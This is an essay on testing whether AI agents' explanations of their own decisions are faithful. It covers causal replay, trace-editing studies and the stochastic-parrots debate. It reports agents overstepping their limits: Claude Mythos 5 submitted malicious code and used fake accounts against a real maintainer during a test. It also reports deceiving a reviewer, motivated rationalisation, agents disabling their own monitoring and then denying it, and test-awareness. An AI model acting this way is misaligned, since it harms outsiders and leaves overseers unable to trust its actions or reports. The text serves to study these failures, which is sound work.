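Suppose the employer has 200 applications for one post and leaves the agent to handle them all, which takes it 41 steps. At step 5 it passes the applications to a helper agent, which returns a few lines on each person, with a travel time instead of the address. At step 12 the main agent notes that our applicant "probably won't stay, long commute". By step 30 the history has grown too long, so the software compacts it, and the note becomes "weak candidate". At step 41 the agent sends her a rejection.

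When the employer asks why, the agent no longer has its note. It may reply "too little experience" because that is a common reason for calling a candidate weak. It can also truthfully deny having seen her postcode, since only the helper read it, even though the two agents together rejected her because of where she lives. In a long task, the decision is often made before the step that carries it out. Asking about step 41 is therefore little use, because almost any agent with "weak candidate" in its prompt would have sent the same message.

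### Rerunning the task from one step

The employer can look for the deciding step without asking the agent anything. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) does this by going back to one step, having the agent take it again, and letting the task run to its end. Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message with a hidden order to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. It makes the decision one step before the tool call that moves the money.

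At step $k$ the agent has a state $s_k$, which is everything in its prompt, and draws an action $a_k$ from the model's distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)$. A replay keeps every earlier step as it was, draws a new $a_k$ from the same distribution, and lets the agent decide everything afterwards. Shah repeats the replay many times, because each draw is random. If the original run ended badly, the effect of step $k$ is

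$$\Delta_k=1-P(\text{bad outcome}\mid a_k\text{ drawn again})$$

For the rejected applicant, 100 reruns from each of four steps might give these results:

| Step drawn again | Reruns that end in rejection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5: pass the applications to the helper | 62 | 0.38 |
| 12: write the note about her commute | 60 | 0.40 |
| 30: compact the history | 100 | 0 |
| 41: send the rejection | 100 | 0 |

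Redrawing step 5 has an effect partly because it also redraws step 12, so the size of the effect can't identify the deciding step. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which is the last point where a new decision could have made the run succeed. In the table, this is step 12.

This rule fails when two steps cause a failure only together. Suppose an applicant loses her interview only if the helper misreads her résumé and the main agent then skips its check, and each mistake has a 30 per cent chance of happening on a rerun. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in $S$ keep their original actions and the agents draw the others again. Then $v(\varnothing)=0.09$, $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0.3$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages what a step adds with and without the other one:

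$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\big]=0.455$$

Each step gets 0.455, and together they account for the full difference of 0.91. Shah tested the software on an artificial run with the same total, and the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for an uninvolved one. In another artificial run with a single deciding step, it found that step.

Shah planted the answer in these toy cases, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how well the method does on real agents. The reruns also need stand-ins for real tools, because otherwise each rerun would send the applicant another rejection. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even with their randomness setting at zero, so Shah measures how often a replay reproduces the original actions.

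Redrawing a step can also miss a cause. An agent that always rejected people from one district would reject our applicant on every rerun, whichever step the rerun started from, so no step would show an effect. To detect the cause, the employer would have to change the postcode and rerun the task. Shah's software allows this, since it can also replace a tool's result, force an action, edit the history or swap the model.

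Replay takes a lot of compute, but reading the transcript instead works badly. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best language-model judges, given the transcript of a failed task, identified the step that caused the failure only about 14 per cent of the time. An agent that explains itself by rereading its own transcript faces much the same problem.

### When later steps undo the change

Replaying a run with an altered step tests an explanation only if the alteration lasts. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning trace, let the agent finish, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how closely the new answer matched the old one. Khanzadeh counted the trace as unfaithful if the answer stayed nearly the same. By this measure, 92 per cent of traces were unfaithful on general knowledge, 96 per cent on science and 20 per cent on mathematics.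 Khanzadeh calls the traces "reasoning theater" and concludes that the model's prior knowledge determines the answer.

The results don't support this, because the agent was free to correct the altered step. Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction later in the trace and returned to its usual answer. A trace that contains the mistake, the correction and an answer based on the correction could be entirely faithful. The mathematics results may have differed because an agent can't so easily replace a wrong calculation with a remembered fact. To show that the trace made no difference, Khanzadeh would have needed runs in which the agent never corrected the altered step and still gave its usual answer.

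The figures are also inconsistent. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but an audit of 30 traces. Tested once each, 30 traces are too few to produce those three percentages. The abstract gives 77 per cent as the highest failure rate, while the results give it as the overall rate.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the maintainer

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have used replays to study a real incident. In July 2026 the Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a task that required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The agent had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. The agent found a project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and thought it was a way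 into the network. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, to accept it. The maintainer never did, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

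XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code during the attack, the agent called them an "honest mistake". It then pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. By the criterion of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the agent's explanation was a knowing falsehood if its plan was still in its context, as its attempt to restore the code suggests. This holds whether or not the agent thought the reviewer was a real person, because the code was deliberate either way.

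In its reasoning, the agent explained itself differently, describing the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters invented by the test's designers. If that was its reason, telling it that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the Institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They summarised the agent's history up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, and let the agent continue from there for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. The clarifications included statements that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

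Anthropic ran its own replays from several points in the same transcript. The first four rows of this table are Anthropic's results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last two come from Järviniemi and colleagues.

| Start of the replay | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early in the run | Its earlier reasoning, to note possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
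| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript, to show that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| About to submit the code | The summary, with all 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| About to submit the code | The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The replays in the fifth row refute the claim that the agent had weighed the evidence and would have stopped if the evidence had been different. They don't show that "they were simulated" was a false explanation, because the clarifications changed what the agent read but not always what it concluded. In some replays it still reasoned, contrary to the summary it was given, that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion may have helped keep it going.

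In the early replays, a note about real people cut the rate of attack from 83 to 13 per cent, which suggests that the agent's reasoning about harm did matter at the start. Later in the attack, similar information made almost no difference. Anthropic suggests that the agent had built up "momentum". The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic edited the agent's reasoning in the early replays and the evidence around it in the later ones, and an agent may defer more to words it believes are its own. Still, an agent's explanation can evidently be right about why it began something and wrong about why it continued, so the employer should ask about both.

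An agent's records can be false, and an honest answer based on false records will be false too. The original summary used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words in all their experiments, and the attacks continued, so the agent didn't need the labels to keep going.

### Asking the same agent directly

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the edited summaries to copies of the agent and asked them about the maintainer instead of letting them work. After about four clarifications, these copies were more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, while the working copies attacked as often as before.

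Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The working copies may have represented the harm and gone ahead anyway. Or they may never have considered it, and the question led the other copies to judge it for the first time. The traces give some support to the second explanation, because possible harm came up in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. An agent that admits afterwards that its action was harmful may therefore be reporting a judgement it made only when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over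 better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without information about the training.

When copies of Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, their arguments were often poor. About 90 per cent of responses cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as a sign that an AI agent ran the project. Such files hold instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so any human developer who uses the assistant might have one. Seventeen per cent included the argument that no responsible test would direct an attack at a stranger, so the stranger must be simulated. This assumes that the attack was part of the test, which was the point in question.

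An agent can act on a bad argument, so these flaws don't make its explanation unfaithful. Their direction is more revealing, because all 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues listed favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of 25 attacks. The longer an attack had lasted, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. Yet Claude Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from those runs and judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of one in only a single run. If the belief had been driving the attack, it should have weakened as this evidence came in, but it grew as the attack went on, as a rationalisation would. The Institute's researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and consider it likely but not proved.

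The timing of the employer's questions therefore matters. An agent that has acted on a bad note for 29 steps may defend it more firmly at step 41 than it would have at step 12.

### Reasons for holding back

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented security tasks to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The models' reasons for not attacking may be more useful than these rates. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account.

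GPT-5.5 went further than Opus 5.5, sometimes developing and testing an attack without trying to deliver it. If both models' explanations are faithful, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often, but not Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility for GPT-5.5 but did not test it.

Opus 5.5's clean record is also hard to interpret, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that the task was a test of their conduct. The same problem affects replays. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. An agent that notices it is in a replay may decide differently from the agent whose decision the replay is supposed to explain.

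### Other agents' accounts

Anthropic had already withdrawn one explanation of this kind. In July 2026 it disclosed three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and it attributed them to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Replays of the incidents gave a different result for each of the three models.

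Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that its stated assumption, though wrong, was part of the reason it attacked.

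Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the setting was real hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. This looks like concealment, but a promise of secrecy might also encourage a model to admit things that aren't true. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need to make the same promise while accusing the model of some things it hadn't done.

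An unreleased research model gave the most creditable explanation, that it stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that the target systems were real. On most reruns, however, it continued the attack. The explanation may still be true of the original run, since the model may not have realised the systems were real in the runs where it continued. But anyone who took the explanation as a description of how the model generally behaves would have been badly misled.

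An agent's denial that it did something is easier to check than its account of why, because the denial can be compared with a log. In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then denied having done so, which the log shows was false. OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The denial was a lie only if the agent still represented what it had done, and it might not have if its context had been compacted.

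### Training models to confess

Developers can also reward an agent for giving a true account of its behavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 trained to follow its answer with a second report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions anything it was unsure of. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting that it had taken a shortcut.

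In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its violations. The rate of false confessions matters as much, for the same reason that the rate of false admissions does.

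Confessions are also narrower in scope than the employer's question, because they cover only whether the agent followed its instructions. An agent could confess to ignoring an instruction about fair treatment without knowing that a postcode was the cause. An agent that had concluded that its target was simulated might find nothing to confess.

### A combined test

The methods described so far can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The following protocol combines them, but no single study has carried it out, and its numbers are invented. After the 41-step task, the employer wants to know whether to believe the agent's explanation, "too little experience, and nothing else mattered."

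1. Find the deciding step. The employer saves the full history, replaces the email tool and any others that affect the outside world with stand-ins, and reruns the task 100 times from a step in the middle. Because redrawing an early step also redraws the later ones, the employer can usually search by halves, which takes about six rounds instead of 41.
2. Find the factors. The search leads to the note at step 12, but the postcode entered the task at step 5, so the employer changes the application there and reruns it 100 times in each version. One version changes only the phone number, to show how much the results vary by chance. Another changes two factors together, in case each is sufficient alone.
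3. Question fresh copies. Each copy receives the history and a single question, so that no answer can influence another. Fifty copies get the open question "Why did you reject her?", 50 get an accusation about her postcode, and 50 get a false accusation about her age. The employer puts the same questions to copies with the history as it stood at step 12, to see what the compaction removed.
4. Ask for predictions. Further copies estimate how many of 100 reruns would end in rejection for each changed application. They don't see the results of step 2.
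5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a different model that reads the same history, asking it about the agent's decision.

Suppose the reruns in step 2 give these results:

| Version of the application | Rejections in 100 reruns | The agent's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | (not asked) |
| New postcode | 8 | 55 |
| Five years' experience | 35 | 10 |
| New postcode and five years' experience | 3 | 8 |
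| Different age | 60 | 62 |
| New phone number | 63 | 62 |

The agent based its decision on both the postcode and the lack of experience, and the postcode had the larger effect. Age made no difference beyond chance. The employer can now score the agent's answers against these results instead of by how plausible they sound. The person scoring them shouldn't know which accusations are true.

| What the employer scores | Agent | Different model |
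|---|---|---|
| Open answers that name experience | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Open answers that name the postcode | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Agreement that the postcode mattered | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Agreement that age mattered | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Average error of the predictions | 16 points | 15 points |

This agent names experience, which is a real factor, but usually leaves out the postcode, which is a bigger one. It agrees with the true accusation two and a half times as often as with the false one, so its admission is some evidence but not much. Its predictions overrate experience, badly underrate the postcode, and are no better than the other model's. The employer should keep the three scores separate, because an average would obscure the 48 answers that left out the postcode by combining them with the 47 correct mentions of experience. If the copies with the earlier history named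 the postcode or the commute much more often, compaction would be the likely cause of the omissions, and keeping the notes would help more than asking better questions.

The employer should also search the reruns for signs that the agent recognised them as a test, and report any it finds separately. With six rounds of search and six versions of the application, the protocol takes about 1,200 reruns of a long task before the agent is asked any questions. That may be practical for a few disputed rejections, but hardly for all 199.

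## What the stochastic-parrots view claims

People use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for several claims that lead to different predictions about an agent under questioning. Even so, many people will conclude that the screening agent is a stochastic parrot if it explains its rejections badly, and that it isn't if it explains them well. The argument behind the phrase is slightly older than the phrase.

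### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from a distinction between form and meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

that pairs each expression $e$ in $E$ with the communicative intents $i$ in $I$ that people can use it to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Intents are about something outside language. Usually this is the physical world, but Bender and Koller also allow abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems.

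They then argue as follows:

1. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings of text.
2. Strings of text are form.
3. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
4. Data that contain only form don't carry enough information to learn that connection.
5. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

The best-known illustration of this view is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

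The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can write "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A accepts the reply because she assumes someone meant it. When a bear later attacks her, A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

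Current models give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the thought experiment as a forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a model has learned from a large share of everything people have written, including a good deal about bears. Still, text evidently contains more usable information about the world than the story suggests. Whether using that information gives a model access to meaning is a separate question, and Bender and Koller would still say it doesn't.

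They do limit the argument, however. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, could not learn to execute programs. But they concede that some of this code consists of unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the right outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these could conceivably learn some of what Java means. They say the same of text paired with photographs or records of interaction. Developers now train many models on images, and reward them when the code they write passes its tests. The first premise is therefore no longer true of most agents, and the argument doesn't apply to them without further work.

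### The parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. One section defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine but without reference to meaning.

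In the same section, Bender, Gebru and colleagues explain why the output seems meaningful anyway. People understand each other by guessing at beliefs and intentions, and they can't help doing the same with a machine's text. They hold that these guesses correspond to nothing in the machine, because its text is not based on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. On this view, an employer who reads "too little experience" as somebody's considered reason would be imagining the mind behind it. They add that such text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth.

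### Three claims under one name

Public discussion tends to treat all this as a single issue. When the Computer History Museum staged a debate between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, its report, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, asked whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. At least three separate claims are involved:

- No meaning: a language model has no access to what its words mean.
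- Recombination only: it doesn't reason, and merely rearranges pieces of text it has seen.
- Empty self-reports: what it says about itself carries no information about how it reached its outputs.

Both papers claim that models have no access to meaning. The 2021 definition also comes close to the recombination claim, since "haphazardly stitching together" describes how a model produces text and suggests that little reasoning is involved. Bender and Koller are more careful, writing that apparent reasoning is *sometimes* a mirage. They cite a study in which Google's model BERT scored impressively on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered versions of the questions that removed the verbal cues. They also grant that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, though only an incomplete reflection of it.

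Neither paper discusses models' explanations of their own outputs, so neither claims that self-reports are empty. Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves is much closer to that claim, but it depends on what a model can draw on when it writes. It would be just as strong if models understood every word.

The no-meaning claim doesn't imply the recombination claim. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, doesn't connect the word "prime" to anything outside its own symbols, yet it follows rules of inference without error, even in proofs of theorems that nobody has stated before. So a system can handle symbols in ways that amount to valid reasoning without access to what they stand for.

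Self-reports could still be informative if the stochastic-parrots view is right. A fuel gauge understands nothing about petrol, but its needle shows how much is in the tank because the fuel level moves the needle. Similarly, if a postcode's influence on the agent's decisions reliably caused the word "postcode" to appear in its explanations, the employer could learn from them why the agent had rejected the applicant, even though she would be doing all the interpreting, as Bender and Koller describe.

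The recombination claim and the empty-report claim are also independent of each other. A system that only stitched phrases together might choose them according to the same cue that swayed its decision, so its report would reflect that cue. A system that reasoned well might still have no access to how it did so.

### What the view's defenders say now

In a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, summarised in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender still defended the claim that language models produce fluent patterns of language without understanding what they mean. She said that the phrase "stochastic parrots" describes these models and was never a label for all AI or an insult.

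*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and repeats the point that readers imagine a mind behind the text. Bender's list of her media work includes an Italian article the two published in March 2026, whose title translates as "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

Some of her remarks go further, towards the recombination claim. In 2023 she told TIME that a machine-learning system can't learn what isn't in its training data, and that anyone who hopes otherwise is hoping for magic. This is true of facts for which the system has no evidence, but it is doubtful if it means that the system can't work out anything its training data don't already state.

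### Evidence from inside the networks

Critics of the view have looked for the "model of the world" that the 2021 paper says is missing. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Its proposed moves were almost always legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from the training data.

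The researchers could also read the position of the pieces from the network's internal states. When they edited those states so that a piece changed colour, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board. A system that stored only which moves tend to follow which would have no internal representation of the board to edit.

Models can also plan. The 2025 Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers also examined how it writes rhyming verse. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the next line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Although the model produces one token at a time, it may choose a token to prepare for one that comes much later.

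These results are strong evidence against "haphazardly" and against the claim that no model of the world lies behind the text. They matter less to Bender and Koller's argument, because the Othello board is an abstract world that the moves largely determine, while a physical object such as a coconut is harder to reconstruct from what people write about it.

### Whether text can fix meaning

Philosophers and linguists have attacked the argument's third and fourth premises. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and notes that it has sometimes been outright confusion. Part of the trouble is that people use the word "meaning" in different senses.

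Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts. Someone who knows that a postcode is part of an address, identifies a small area and helps the post arrive knows much of what "postcode" means, even if they have never seen one. Text is full of such relations, so a model could learn them from text. Bender and Koller anticipate a similar objection and reply that relations between forms leave out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents about the world.

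Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) starts from the familiar idea in the philosophy of language that a speaker's words refer to things partly because of how a whole community has used them. In Hilary Putnam's example, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms. If a model's words inherit their reference from human writers in this way, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though the octopus can't recognise one. But it is open to dispute whether a model belongs to the community in the required sense.

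In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that a model that had perfectly learned the probabilities of text would contain enough information to determine which sentences follow from which. The proof assumes that writers are cooperative and avoid saying what is already obvious. Such writers rarely add "she has an animal" after "she has a dog", and that rarity is evidence that having a dog entails having an animal. The theorem shows that form can carry more information about meaning than the fourth premise suggests, but it doesn't show that any existing model has learned which sentences follow from which, because real writers repeat themselves and real models are imperfect.

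### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and people often cite these results as refuting the stochastic-parrots view. One example is enough to show how far the results bear on each of its claims.

The problem called 3-SAT starts with a formula such as

$$(x_1\lor \lnot x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_2\lor x_4)$$

and asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. With $n$ variables, trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. Better methods existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, put a limit on them. It said that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$.

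Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves this hypothesis false. It gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, in 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a Lean version of the proof confirms the result. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

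This is strong evidence against the claim that models only recombine text. Nobody had found the proof before, so it wasn't in the training data. The existing literature would, if anything, have misled a model that only imitated it. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other results about which problems are hard, so papers on the subject contain many sentences that begin by assuming it.

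Luck is a poor explanation of how the model found the proof, though a defender of the stochastic-parrots view might offer it. A proof fails if a single essential step is wrong. If finding this one had required only 100 correct choices between two options, a blind guesser would have succeeded about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, far more attempts than 14 million tokens allow.

The defender might also say that the model combined known techniques. It may well have, since the paper cites 92 earlier works. Fortnow admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs so soon, but he still believes that the larger problem of P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques, and people ordinarily call it reasoning when they work out which ones to combine, and how, so that the conclusion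 follows. If "recombination" includes this kind of work, saying that the model did it is not a criticism.

The proof bears less directly on the no-meaning claim. Bender and Koller allow that language can be about abstract worlds, and the meaning of a 3-SAT formula is the set of true/false assignments that satisfy it. A model that can devise a new way to count those assignments seems to understand well how they relate to the formula. But Lean can check the same proof without understanding anything, so a defender of the claim could hold that the model also needed only form. Skill with 3-SAT also doesn't show that a model knows what a word like "coconut" refers to.

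The proof is almost no evidence about whether the model's self-reports are accurate. If someone asked the model how it got the idea, it could invent a story and the theorem would still be true, because Lean checked only the theorem. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly and then described a method it hadn't used. At most, a model that reasons well might be better at inferring its reasons from the transcript, but an equally capable outsider could do that too.

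Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that language models can succeed at a task without correctly explaining why, or give a correct explanation without succeeding. He gave models two tasks, making programs run faster and tuning the settings for training other models, and compared how often their actions worked with how often their stated reasons matched the measurements. In the task where the models could observe less of what caused the results, their actions worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the other task, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions worked.

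The explanations sounded equally coherent. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because there were only two tasks and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined difference runs from 33 to 91 points. The explanations were also about why an action would work, rather than why the model chose it. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat competence as a sign that an explanation is true.

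### What each claim predicts about the agent

The no-meaning claim predicts little about how the agent would answer the employer's questions. Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", one that requires it to connect words to the world. But the postcode and the years of experience are both text in the files the agent used to make its decision, so a system without access to meaning could still trace which piece of text had affected its verdict. If the agent did well on another question, such as one about a closed bridge or a cancelled ferry, a defender of the claim could reply that the test hadn't been sensitive enough, or that the employer had supplied the meaning herself.

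The recombination claim makes firmer predictions. Each of the agent's answers should resemble what people usually say in reply to such a question, so it should sound right on its own. But the answers wouldn't follow from a single rule, so a long series of them should contain contradictions. DeepSeek-R1's excuse for omitting Einstein, for example, would have excluded Marie Curie too. The agent should also do worse on combinations that no hiring guide discusses, such as a requirement of five years' experience on one side of the river and two on the other. Consistent, correct answers over many unfamiliar cases would count against the claim. Wrong answers wouldn't confirm it, because an agent could be mistaken about the basis for its decision and still reason well from that mistake.

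The empty-report claim allows the most exact statement. Let $E$ be the agent's explanation, $B$ the basis of its decision and $T$ the text that anyone could read, here the advertisement, the résumé and the verdict. If self-reports carry no information of their own, then for any two possible bases $b$ and $b'$,

$$P(E\mid B=b,\,T=t)=P(E\mid B=b',\,T=t)$$

Once the documents and the verdict are fixed, the explanation doesn't depend on what decided the case, and the same must hold for answers to hostile questions. An admission about the postcode would then have a likelihood ratio of one, so the employer would learn nothing from it that she couldn't have inferred from the documents.

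To test this, researchers could train two copies of the agent, one to reject people for their postcode and the other for inexperience, without training either to explain itself. They would then pick an applicant whom both copies reject and ask each copy the same questions. If the claim is right, the two sets of answers will be alike, apart from chance. In the invented results of the combined test, the agent agreed with the true accusation far more often than with the false one, and a different model that had read the same history did almost the same. The agent's result alone looks like self-knowledge, but the claim would predict the similarity between the two models.

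The stochastic-parrots view is already false as a claim about every self-report. In *Context or Knowledge*, researchers altered only the models' stored states, and the models changed their account of where an answer had come from. Atkinson and colleagues' largest model reported preferences that it had learned only by making choices. The view may still be true of explanations for hiring decisions.

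A defender could also weaken the claim by counting the agent's reasoning trace as part of $T$. The equation would then hold even for an agent that accurately repeated a trace that had guided its decision, and such an explanation is far from empty.

| Claim | What it predicts under questioning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No meaning | Eventual failure on questions that depend on the world outside the text, but nothing definite about explanations of decisions made from files | Reliable answers about new physical situations, although defenders can attribute the meaning to the listener |
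| Recombination only | Answers that sound right singly, contradict one another in a long series and fail on unfamiliar cases | Consistent, correct answers over many unfamiliar cases |
| Empty self-reports | The same explanations and admissions whatever the basis, if the documents and verdict are the same | Explanations that change with the basis while the text stays the same |

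## What passing or failing the tests would show

Suppose the screening agent does well in the combined test. It names the postcode when the postcode mattered, denies that age did, and correctly predicts the verdicts on changed applications. Many people would conclude that it can't be a stochastic parrot, on the following grounds:

1. An agent survives adversarial questioning about its decisions only if its answers track their basis, meaning that a different basis would have led to different answers.
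2. A stochastic parrot's answers can't track the basis of its decisions.
3. An agent that survives is therefore not a stochastic parrot.

The second premise, that a parrot couldn't track the basis for its decisions, depends on what "parrot" means. It is true by definition if a parrot is a system whose self-reports are empty. It doesn't hold if a parrot is a system that fits the no-meaning or recombination claim, since such a system could still give informative reports. So the argument can directly refute only the empty-report claim, and only if an agent must track the basis for its decisions to survive the questions.

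### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could answer any question without working anything out. He was attacking the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That idea is often drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

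Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine needs only this list:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

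The machine continues like this for the rest of the hour. It would pass the test, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies comes from its programmers.

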